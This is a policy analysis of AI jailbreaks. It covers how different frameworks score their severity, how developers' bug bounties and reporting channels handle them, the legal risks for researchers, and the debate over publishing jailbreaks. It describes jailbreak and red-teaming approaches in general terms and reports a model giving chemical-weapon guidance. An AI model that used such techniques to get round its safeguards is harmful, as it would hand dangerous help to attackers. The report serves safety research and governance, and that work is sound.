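If attackers who use this prompt for hacking get only scripts that they could copy from a tutorial, the capability gain is zero and the prompt rates CJS-0 under Anthropic's rules. The assessor then doesn't consider breadth, whereas 0DIN gave the prompt 5.6 of its 8.3 points for its reach across vendors, models and subjects.

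The ratings swap places if the prompt works on only one of the 25 models and for only one purpose, but there uncovers serious software flaws that no other tool can find. Even if 0DIN added a hacking test and the answers were perfect, the score would be low:

10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.04 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.30 × 1) = 3.56.

On Anthropic's scale, this version could get the maximum score for capability gain, and reviewers could raise its final level if the flaws were in widely used software.

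For a government deciding whether one model poses an emergency, CJS is the better guide, because the first version of the prompt gives hackers nothing and the second could give them a great deal. 0DIN's score suits a bug bounty programme, because a prompt that works on four companies' models reveals a shared weakness that all four would want to know about. Reach may also give early warning, since a prompt that works on 20 models has a fair chance of working on the next one. If that model is much better at hacking, the prompt that produced tutorial scripts could start producing real exploits. Developers should rescore old CJS-0 findings whenever they release a more capable model.

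### When a rival's weakness lowers the score

There is a strong practical argument for the moving baseline. Without it, each newly jailbroken model that could explain a ten-year-old attack would cause alarm, and developers would spend time blocking information that anyone can find. They would also block more defenders, who need that information for their work.

But the baseline includes other companies' models. Tom's Hardware mentions language models with fewer safeguards among the alternatives that can reduce a jailbreak's capability gain. If the easiest model to jailbreak can do the same work, a jailbreak of the best-defended model adds little capability and gets a low severity rating, so one company's neglect of safeguards makes other companies' failures look less serious.

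The problem gets worse when two companies use each other's models as the baseline. Suppose their models are the only tools that can write a certain kind of exploit, and researchers jailbreak both. Each company can score its own jailbreak at zero because the other's model can do the same thing. Neither then has an urgent reason to act, although repairing both models would stop attackers from using them to write the exploit.

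A score of zero is a good reason for a government not to shut down only one of the two models, since doing so would achieve almost nothing, but it is misleading as a guide to whether the companies should fix them. A better baseline would exclude rival commercial models, which their developers can still repair, and count only what nobody can take back, such as published hacking tools and open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Another option is to follow CVSS and report two scores, one for what the jailbroken model can do and one for how much that currently adds to the baseline.

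Weak models can raise a jailbreak technique's 0DIN score, because each model the technique breaks adds to the count. 0DIN limits this by rejecting techniques that work only on Grok, Mistral or Cohere's Command R models, which it found too willing to break content rules.

On the Forum's scale, a jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain, a 3, if the jailbroken model attacks about as well as one without safeguards. If that means the same model without its own safeguards, a 3 would indicate much less danger for a model slightly better than existing tools than for one that is far better at hacking, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

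### Adding up the scores

The scores on each axis are ranks. A 2 is worse than a 1, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, or that one step in discoverability matters as much as one step in capability gain. Adding ranks can therefore put very different jailbreaks on the same level. Take two invented cases under Anthropic's draft:

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Sum |
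|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Jailbreak B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Jailbreak A gives expert hackers a great deal of help with a single flaw, but it is secret and very hard to use. Jailbreak B helps a little with a few tasks and is somewhat easier to find and use. An intelligence service would much prefer A, but a petty criminal could do more with B.

Adding the scores is correct if they behave like logarithms, so that each extra point on any axis multiplies the risk by the same number. If that number is 3, a jailbreak with four points in total carries 3<sup>4</sup>, or 81, times the risk of one with no points. Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests that it had something like this in mind. The scheme also needs a special rule for zero capability gain. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing should add no risk, however many people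 can use it, but a score of zero on a logarithmic scale multiplies the risk by 3<sup>0</sup>, or 1, which leaves the risk from the other axes unchanged.

Developers could test whether the steps are equal, for instance by asking security experts to rank past jailbreaks by danger and comparing their ranking with the calculated one. Until someone does, a difference of about a point between two jailbreaks means very little.

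0DIN's weighted sum has a similar weakness. The formula alone would give 7.0 to a technique that got past every model on every subject but produced worthless answers, slightly more than the 6.95 in 0DIN's example. 0DIN prevents this by accepting a submission for a bounty only if the answer scores at least 70% on the relevant test, or 80% for copyrighted text.

Breadth may also be a poorer sign of danger than it seems. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) describes a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques was a poor indicator of skill. The stage of the attack was a better one. About 67% of the accounts used AI for preparation such as writing malware, but only 6.5%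 used it to move through a network they had already entered, which is much harder. The study classified attackers, not jailbreaks, so it bears on the scales only indirectly, but it suggests that a jailbreak that enables one difficult late step could matter more than one that enables ten easy early ones.

### What the scales miss about real attacks

A jailbreak's severity is only part of its risk. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that risk assessment involves identifying a hazard, estimating its frequency and working out its consequences, and that tests of a model's abilities do only some of this. The Forum's likelihood scores describe how easily someone could find and use a jailbreak, but they don't show whether anyone is using it. For ordinary software flaws, EPSS uses data on attacks to estimate the likelihood of exploitation. A similar estimate for jailbreaks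 would need misuse records, most of which developers keep private.

A jailbreak's consequences also depend on where the model is running. The same technique might make a shop's chatbot write something embarrassing, or make an agent with access to a company's servers delete the company's data. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that people should judge an incident by results such as unauthorised access, not by the technique alone. No developer can know every customer's set-up, so businesses would have to adjust the published rating themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most never adjusted their CVSS scores.

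### Who can judge the gain, and who should

To score capability gain, an assessor has to know what skilled attackers can already do, and even specialists disagree about that. When Anthropic introduced its first Mythos model in April 2026, governments met with banks to discuss the threat, but many security professionals thought the alarm was overblown. CNA's *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* quotes Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, on a "really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". One researcher with early access said that for months, if not years, AI had been finding more flaws than they could handle, but acknowledged that Mythos could find more with a weaker prompt, which lowers the skill an attacker needs.

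When scoring jailbreak severity, Anthropic gives most weight to help that is useful to experts, which makes sense for the most sophisticated attacks. But novices far outnumber experts, and IT-Online reports that AI can now carry out late-stage attack techniques for people who lack the knowledge. A jailbreak that makes thousands of amateurs competent might do more total damage than one that makes a few experts faster. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that few published risk models explain how AI's cyber abilities translate into real risk, so assessors have little basis for judging which kind of jailbreak is worse.

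An assessor can replace some of this guesswork with testing, by giving the same task to the jailbroken model, other models and standard security tools and comparing the results. The comparison still depends on the difficulty of the task and the skill of the people running the other tools, but outsiders can at least repeat it.

Developers have good reason to want low ratings. The companies that wrote both cyber scales also make the models that the scales will rate, and a high rating could drive away customers or lead to government intervention. Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* describes the Forum's work as drawing on the expertise of its member firms and outside specialists. Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors running their own scoring systems. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level offers some protection, but a developer can still give a low rating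 at the outset by finding another tool that seems comparable, scoring the capability gain at zero and ending the assessment there. Anthropic's verdict on the Amazon report depended on such a comparison, which Anthropic ran itself.

Developers have to take part in rating severity because they know their models best, can compare a jailbroken model with a version that has no safeguards, and can start on a repair within hours. It seems reasonable for them to give a quick provisional rating and for someone else to check the serious cases.

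CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, proposes that two US agencies do this, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on models from across the industry, which would also expose the case of two companies excusing themselves by pointing at each other. They would then rate it on four axes:

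- universality, or how many requests and subjects it works on
- depth, meaning whether it works for a single exchange, a long conversation or extended work as an agent
- unlocks, or how dangerous the resulting output is and whether people could get it elsewhere
- diffusion, or how many people can obtain or reproduce it

It is useful to also measure depth, or how far into an attack a jailbreak keeps working, because some jailbreaks fail after the first step. If the government grades severity, it could bring its own bias. In June, for example, the administration judged Anthropic's safeguards while it was already fighting the company in court. An independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports could grade them instead.

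Resilient Cyber would prefer to bring the work under an existing standards organisation such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8, also covers problems such as poisoned training data and misaligned agents. Resilient Cyber's author has a stake in the project as a founding member, but the concern that every company and regulator could end up with a different scale is fair.

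### Harms outside cybersecurity

Anthropic's scale and the Forum's rate only cyber jailbreaks. Neither covers a prompt that gets a model to give reliable help with a biological weapon, although such a prompt could be far more dangerous than any jailbreak they do cover. 0DIN's tests cover more subjects. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) lists seven active scoring attributes, which cover illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright. But 0DIN measures how much prohibited content an answer contains, so an answer may get a perfect score for information that is already in a library. The Harry Potter test is an extreme case, because the answer that would score highest is a chapter that millions of people own.

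Cybersecurity is a practical place to start because an assessor can run an exploit on a test network and see whether it works. Assessors can't safely or legally test most instructions for a weapon, so assessments of capability gain in biology depend more on expert opinion, and the experts may be unable to publish their reasons.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US proposal from November 2026, would have health, defence and intelligence agencies work with the national laboratories and the standards agency NIST to define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would publish the levels within six months, along with the safeguards each requires. The proposal follows the way the United States already classifies nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The levels would apply to AI models, not individual jailbreaks,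 but they could give assessors a common starting point, since the same jailbreak matters more on a model with a higher hazard level.

Capability gain is the wrong measure for some harms. If a jailbroken model produces a fake sexual image of a real person, that person suffers even if other tools could have made the same image. The attacker gains almost no capability in that case, so a scale like Anthropic's, if extended to images without other changes, would rate the case as informational. Defamation and targeted harassment raise the same problem. A scale for these jailbreaks would have to be based on the injury to the victim.

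## What happens today when someone finds and reports a jailbreak?

Developers often learn about jailbreaks from outsiders, as Anthropic did from Amazon's researchers in June. Ordinary software flaws have an established reporting procedure, but someone who finds a jailbreak first has to work out which company will accept the report, whether they will ever be free to discuss it, and whether their testing broke the terms of service or the law.

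### How software companies handle a reported flaw

The norm in software is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which usually has four steps:

1. The finder sends the company a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The company confirms the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The company prepares a fix during an embargo, an agreed period in which the finder keeps the details secret.
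4. The company releases the fix, and the finder or the company publishes an account of the flaw so that users know why they need to update.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives 90 days as the usual embargo before the finder of a flaw publishes it. This gives the company a chance to fix the flaw before criminals hear of it. Because the finder can publish afterwards, the company gains little by ignoring the report. Anthropic allows less time when it finds flaws in other people's software. It normally aims to publish the details after 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity, and after 45 days for others.

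Many flaws are in components that dozens of companies use, and the finder may not know who they all are. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has handled such cases since 1988. According to AI Frontiers, CERT/CC receives reports, works with all the affected companies on fixes and helps arrange the embargo. It then publishes an advisory once the fixes are out, so no single company can keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

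### What 264 AI companies accept

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how far AI companies have adopted these practices. The University of Edinburgh researchers compiled a sample of 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists, ranging from model developers such as OpenAI to makers of data-science tools. They searched for each company's reporting policy on bug bounty platforms, on the web and in a standard file that websites use to publish security contacts, then checked the company's own site. They also used archived copies to trace changes to the policies up to August 2025.

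They found no public reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the rest gave only a contact address. Just 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies.

The 36% figure overstates the problem for jailbreaks. Most people would want to report a jailbreak to the model's developer, and only 8% of model developers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data-science platforms. But someone who jailbreaks a shopping assistant or a writing tool may not know whose model it runs on, and the developer may never see the report unless the tool's maker passes it on.

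A company can have a reporting channel and still not accept jailbreak reports. Piao and colleagues counted how many policies named each type of AI problem and how many of those accepted reports about it.

| Type of problem | Policies that name it | Policies that accept it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
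| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |

Companies were most willing to hear about problems that hurt them or their customers. A developer loses intellectual property when someone extracts its model, and a data leak exposes its users. But the victims of a jailbreak are often people with no relationship to the company.

These are small numbers, and Piao and colleagues point out that a company whose policy never mentions AI may still accept AI reports in practice. Policies are also changing quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic have opened new channels since the study ended.

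### Why companies turn jailbreaks away

Google told researchers that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI argued in its 2024 bounty terms on Bugcrowd that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Piao and colleagues also recorded companies' stated reasons for excluding AI problems in general. Eight companies said such reports showed too little impact, and five said the behaviour was hard to reproduce.

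Google's argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session comes from ordinary security, where the main question is often whether an attacker can reach someone else's data or account. The argument holds for trivial jailbreaks, such as getting a chatbot to swear, which affect nobody else. It fails for the most serious ones, because a user who gets a chatbot to write a working exploit can use it to attack other people.

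Nobody can fix jailbreaks completely, which is a good reason not to pay for every one reported. Shen and colleagues found in 2023 that small changes in wording could revive a blocked prompt, so a bounty hunter might submit endless variations of the same trick. Developers still have good reason to accept reports, because they can block a particular technique, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report. AI Frontiers adds that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

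Companies are right that many jailbreaks have no security impact, but they could exclude those and accept the rest. OpenAI (2026) already has a workable reproducibility rule for prompt injection, which is to accept an attack that succeeds at least half the time. It could set a similar threshold for jailbreaks.

### The channels at five developers

OpenAI has three bounty programmes for different kinds of findings. The security bounty covers ordinary flaws in the company's systems. In March 2026 it added a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as prompt injection, leaks of its proprietary information and ways for banned users to regain access. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from that programme, although it may reward a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has a clear fix.

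OpenAI pays for jailbreaks mainly through private campaigns on particular harms, currently biology. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five biology questions in a set, starting from a fresh chat and without triggering moderation. OpenAI has since doubled the reward to $50,000 and moved the programme to GPT-5.6.

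Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which runs on HackerOne, offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to harmful biology questions. Accepted participants receive the questions and free access to a copy of the latest model with its classifiers. In 2024, when the programme was open only to invited researchers, Anthropic paid up to $15,000.

Anthropic runs a separate public bounty for flaws in its infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks are out of scope there too, but Anthropic gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. The company opened a fourth route, a HackerOne channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, when that model came back online after the June shutdown.

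According to AI Frontiers, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google has a separate reward programme for abuse of its products, but it directs people who find a jailbreak to the feedback buttons inside the product. There they can mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form explaining why it is illegal in their country. Neither option has a place to describe a technique that works on hundreds of requests, and Google doesn't promise to act on reports made either way.

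SpaceXAI asks people to email its safety team about model problems. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, emailed the team a universal jailbreak with screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. A report this serious deserved an answer from a person, though one case does not show how SpaceXAI handles every report.

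| Channel | Jailbreaks it takes | Top reward | Can the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bio bounty | Universal, biology, from accepted applicants | $50,000 | No, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal, biology, from accepted applicants | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's permission, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber channel | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, from anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
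| Anthropic's email address | Any | None offered | Unclear |
| SpaceXAI's email address | Any | None offered | Unclear |
| Google's in-product feedback | Individual answers only | None | No stated terms |

OpenAI pays far more for ordinary security flaws. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports that the company's top reward for an exceptional flaw rose to nearly $172,000 in November. More broadly, Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with published rewards for AI flaws, and none paid more for an AI flaw than for the most serious ordinary one.

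The pay is also uncertain. A researcher could spend weeks on GPT-5.5, answer four of the five questions and receive whatever smaller sum OpenAI chose to give. Someone who answered all five a day after the first winner could not claim the main prize. These terms may suit a hobbyist or a salaried academic better than a skilled professional with other offers. Barton-Cooper and his co-author Adam Gleave cite an earlier warning from Anthropic that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate and well-paid channels.

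### Closed for biology, open for hacking

Anthropic treats people who find biology jailbreaks very differently from people who find cyber jailbreaks. Researchers must apply to join the biology programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may tell people that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need Anthropic's express permission to reveal any jailbreak they found, the test questions, details of the safeguards or who else took part. Anthropic may use and publish the data they submit indefinitely.

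Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing anything, but Anthropic pays nothing for the report. According to AI Frontiers, the finder may publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same technique to other developers whose models it affects. These terms are close to the norm for software vulnerabilities, except that Anthropic sets no deadline after which the finder can publish without its agreement.

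Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains the difference. The timing supports this, since Anthropic opened the cyber channel just after a cyber jailbreak had left it without its best model for 18 days, when it badly needed to show that it took such reports seriously.

There are also good reasons to be more careful with biology. A published exploit is much less useful once customers have updated their software, but instructions for making a pathogen stay useful for years. A biology programme also needs a set of dangerous questions and a guide to what a good answer contains, and both would help an attacker. This justifies screening the people who see that material, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic has no open channel for someone who has found a biology jailbreak on their own and doesn't need the material.

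### The complaints of Barton-Cooper and Gleave

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued that there is no good way to report a jailbreak. They object that most companies have no official reporting route, that non-disclosure agreements are too broad, and that developers grade reports about their own models.

Gleave is the chief executive of FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release. He therefore knows the system first-hand, and he is criticising companies his organisation works with. But FAR.AI could benefit if developers or governments relied more on outside testers. Barton-Cooper writes partly from his own experience of submitting a report that produced no result. Their factual claims about OpenAI's and Anthropic's confidentiality terms match the companies' own pages.

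They overstate one point when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic accepts such reports by email, though that is a weak substitute for a proper channel. The company promises a reply within three business days in its public bounty policy, but it is unclear whether that covers these reports, which the policy puts out of scope.

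The objection to the non-disclosure agreements is strongest for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. If the flaw were in ordinary software, CERT/CC would notify everyone affected. Under the biology bounties, a researcher who reports a technique to one developer may be unable to warn the others. Anthropic requires participants to get its consent before disclosing any jailbreak outside the programme, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. A researcher could ask for permission, but the developer has no obvious duty to give it, and the other models stay exposed in the meantime.

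This is an odd result for Anthropic in particular, because its public bounty does the opposite and promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. Its biology programme would be safer for everyone if it made the same promise.

The companies also decide which reports count. Anthropic awards money at its sole discretion, using an internal grading guide, and a participant who disagrees cannot show the evidence to anyone else. FAR.AI has personal contacts at several companies. Gleave says developers listen to its findings but still dispute their severity, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act.

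Barton-Cooper and Gleave give another reason a developer might not answer a report. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a known danger could later help someone sue the company for negligence. This incentive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not show that it explains any particular failure to respond. Outsiders could not distinguish it from an overworked safety team or a neglected inbox.

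Some researchers have responded by staying out of the official programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one user of the technology forum Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought signing the agreement was a lot to ask. Others publish their jailbreaks on X, which warns the public but also lets anyone misuse the technique before a fix exists.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, considered reporting channels and bounties in its Summer 2026 index. It gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. Those grades also cover the companies' own testing, so they are only a rough guide to how each company treats a jailbreak report. They suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with paid jailbreak bounties, are not much better at risk assessment than Google DeepMind.

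### The case for confidentiality

AI developers have a better case for secrecy than software companies do. Publishing a software flaw does limited damage once users have installed the patch, but a jailbreak that has been fixed may work again when reworded, or work unchanged on another company's model. If a finder publishes the exact prompt a day after the fix, attackers get a tested prompt to start from.

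The model's answers can also be dangerous, because proving that a biology jailbreak works requires a researcher to produce the material that the safeguards exist to prevent. No developer could responsibly let participants in these programmes post that material online. Participants may also learn details of how a classifier works, which would help people evade it if published.

A confidential programme can also test safeguards before the public depends on them. Anthropic used its 2024 and 2025 bounties to let outsiders attack classifiers it had not yet deployed. This would have been much harder if every participant had been free to describe the system.

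These arguments justify keeping prompts, answers, test questions and classifier designs secret. They are much weaker reasons to hide whether anyone has found a universal jailbreak, how long the repair took, or whether the company disputed the report. An attacker learns very little from those facts, but customers and governments could use them to judge how much to trust a model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that the harmful details should stay confidential, but want researchers to be able to describe their work in general terms after a fix. Eventually, they would like an independent clearinghouse to handle the reports.

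### Terms of service and account bans

A researcher may violate a developer's terms of service before reporting anything. These terms generally forbid bypassing safeguards or seeking harmful output, and a tester has to attempt both. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the terms of seven major companies in early 2024 and found that these rules also applied to good-faith research.

The most likely penalty is a ban. Longpre and colleagues, who include many researchers in this field, knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, an image generator company, suspended accounts most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly banned an artist who was showing that its model could reproduce copyrighted images. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and the company blocked payment cards and email addresses,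 which made it hard to open a new account.

Losing an account can end a professional researcher's project. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers respond to this risk by choosing safer subjects, waiting to see what happens to others, or sharing results only with close contacts. Many prefer to test open-weight models, because no company can cut off access to a copy on their own computer. This protects them but leaves the most widely used commercial models with less outside scrutiny.

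The evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had chosen to do this work. It probably misses people the rules deterred from doing it, so it cannot show how common the problem is. Terms and enforcement may also have changed since 2024.

Developers cannot simply stop banning people who attack their models, because a criminal and a researcher looking for the same jailbreak may send identical prompts. Account bans are also one of the few safeguards that still work after a prompt has got past the others.

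### Hacking and copyright law

Under US law, someone who finds a jailbreak could also be sued. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have, and a developer could argue that jailbreaking does this. Longpre and colleagues point out that OpenAI, in its copyright dispute with The New York Times, described the newspaper's testing of ChatGPT as hacking.

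It is doubtful that an ordinary jailbreak violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break this law merely by misusing information they are allowed to access. A user who types an unusual prompt into their own account has not entered anyone else's. But the court left open whether violating a limit set only by contract can make access unlawful, and a researcher may not want to pay for a lawsuit to settle the question.

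Criminal charges are less likely, because in 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing for a security flaw or vulnerability in a way designed to avoid harm. A tester who gets a model to help with a cyberattack could reasonably claim to have found such a flaw, but that claim might be harder to make for one who gets it to write racist abuse. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

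The other main risk comes from section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Lawmakers mainly had copy protection on films and software in mind. It is uncertain whether a refusal or a classifier counts as such a measure, because a jailbreak usually changes what a model writes without giving anyone access to a protected work.

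Researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 for studies of bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress, who decides on exemptions every three years on the advice of the Copyright Office, refused it in October 2024. The Copyright Office recognised that the research was valuable but concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over accounts and services, and that an exemption would not remove them.

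That reasoning is fair but incomplete. An exemption would not have restored any suspended accounts, but it would have removed one threat that a hostile company could make. The refusal did not make jailbreak research illegal, but it left researchers as unsure of their legal position as before. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

### Material that nobody may possess

A company's permission does not always make a test legal. Longpre and colleagues note that deliberately getting a model to produce certain content can be a crime even as a test, especially with models that generate images or video.

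Child sexual abuse imagery is the clearest example. US federal law makes it a crime to possess such images and has no exception for research. A narrow defence covers someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, but it is of little use to someone who set out to create them. Testers therefore cannot lawfully check whether a jailbreak produces these images, and developers may know less about how well their safeguards work here than in cybersecurity.

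In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. Under the law at the time, even a developer testing its own model risked committing an offence.

Prior approval seems right here, because offenders could easily abuse a general research defence. But requiring approval in advance does little to help an independent researcher who stumbles on such a jailbreak. The researcher's safest course is to stop at once and report the problem without trying to reproduce it, although most companies' bounty rules ask for reports of problems that the company can reproduce.

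### A legal and a technical safe harbour

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to people who test their models in good faith. Safe harbours for security research were already common in software, but they typically covered problems like unauthorised account access. Longpre and colleagues wanted to extend them to any behaviour that a developer's usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks.

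Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue a researcher who follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and waive any terms of service that prohibit the testing. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

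Under the technical safe harbour, a developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers and would restore any account it had suspended by mistake. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to separate researchers from attackers. Universities or nonprofits could approve people in advance and take responsibility for how those people use their access, or the developer could run a transparent appeals process for people it has already banned.

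In return, researchers would stay within the agreed scope, avoid harming users or looking at their data, promptly report what they found, and keep it confidential for an agreed time.

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain legal protection just by calling themselves researchers, because the promise depends on a person's conduct, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who found a jailbreak and used it to break into a hospital would not be protected. Examining conduct afterwards does not solve the problem of account access. If a developer leaves a suspicious account open while it works out who the owner is, an attacker may get what they wanted before it finishes. For the most dangerous subjects, approving researchers in advance is therefore much safer than letting them appeal after a ban.

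The proposal acknowledges that a company's promise not to sue cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and that no promise from a developer makes it lawful to generate illegal images. It suggests that governments may need to write some protections into law.

Who judges good faith matters as much as the promise itself. In 2024, Anthropic and Meta each kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher whose findings embarrassed one of these companies would have had to trust it to judge fairly when it had the most reason not to.

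Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still somewhat unclear. By August 2025, Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that did not. They did not assess whether the clauses protected people testing for jailbreaks, and many of the policies that mention AI exclude jailbreaks altogether.

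Anthropic has changed its position less. The disclosure policy that Anthropic (2026) closed in May excluded adversarial testing of its models but invited people to email any jailbreaks they found. The public bounty that replaced it no longer lists such testing as a separate exclusion, but jailbreaks are still out of scope. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against anyone who, in its "sole determination", follows the policy in good faith. It is unclear whether someone who emails a jailbreak counts as following the policy. HackerOne's record for the bounty has a separate entry for an AI safe harbour, which was blank in May 2026.

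Anthropic could still ban a researcher's account despite its promise not to sue them. Participants in its closed biology programme are better off because they get a version of the model set aside for authorised attacks. Someone who tests the public version on their own has no such arrangement and may lose their account before finding anything to report.

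## When should a jailbreak be made public, and who should coordinate?

Someone who finds a jailbreak could publish its existence, the models it affects, the general method, the exact prompt or the answers it produced. Arguments for openness mostly support publishing that a jailbreak exists and which models it affects, while arguments for secrecy mostly concern prompts and answers, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Coordination is also difficult because several developers may need to hear about the same jailbreak, and today the finder usually has to tell each of them.

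### The case for publishing

One argument for publishing jailbreaks is that the prospect gives companies a deadline to fix them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, cite research showing that outside disclosure made software companies release patches much sooner. But *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* reports that the attacks that broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used publicly documented techniques that other developers already blocked. Publication had evidently not led every developer to block them, though a ranking that names the weak models may put more pressure on developers than scattered papers did.

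Customers and governments also need to know how far they can trust a model. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the company's account of the model's abilities and safeguards, disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks. A hospital choosing a model can use that fact, while an attacker learns little from it except that a search may succeed. This is a good reason to publish that a jailbreak exists, how severe it is and how long the repair took, but not the prompt.

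Researchers need more detail, because they cannot check a claimed weakness or test a defence against it without a working example. Controlled access can meet much of that need. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards weaken over several turns of conversation, keeps its successful prompts private but invites researchers to request them. The drawback is that one person then decides who counts as a researcher.

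Publication can also warn other developers whose models have the same weakness, but it informs attackers at the same time. If someone notified each developer privately, the developers would get the same warning with less risk.

### The case against

A software advisory often describes a flaw without supplying a working attack, so an attacker still needs skill and time to write one. But publishing the prompt for a jailbreak often supplies the working attack, which anyone can copy and use. This applies most to single prompts that work on the first try. A beginner gains much less from reading about a technique that requires an expert to steer the model through a long conversation.

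Waiting for a fix also removes less of the danger than it does with conventional software, since a fix may be partial and cannot reach downloaded copies of open-weight models. Maple and colleagues treated each release decision for their MLCommons benchmark as irreversible, because nobody can take back a published result, and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. They also had a scientific reason for secrecy, since developers can train their models on published test prompts and raise their scores without making the models more secure.

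All this assumes that publication gives attackers something they lack. If thousands of people already share a prompt, one more copy adds little. *Blind Compliance* (2026) compares persona-based jailbreaks with coercive control, a pattern of domination in abusive relationships. It reproduces the text of a jailbreak because the text already circulated freely among jailbreakers, its creator had publicly taken credit for it, and the analysis depended on its exact words.

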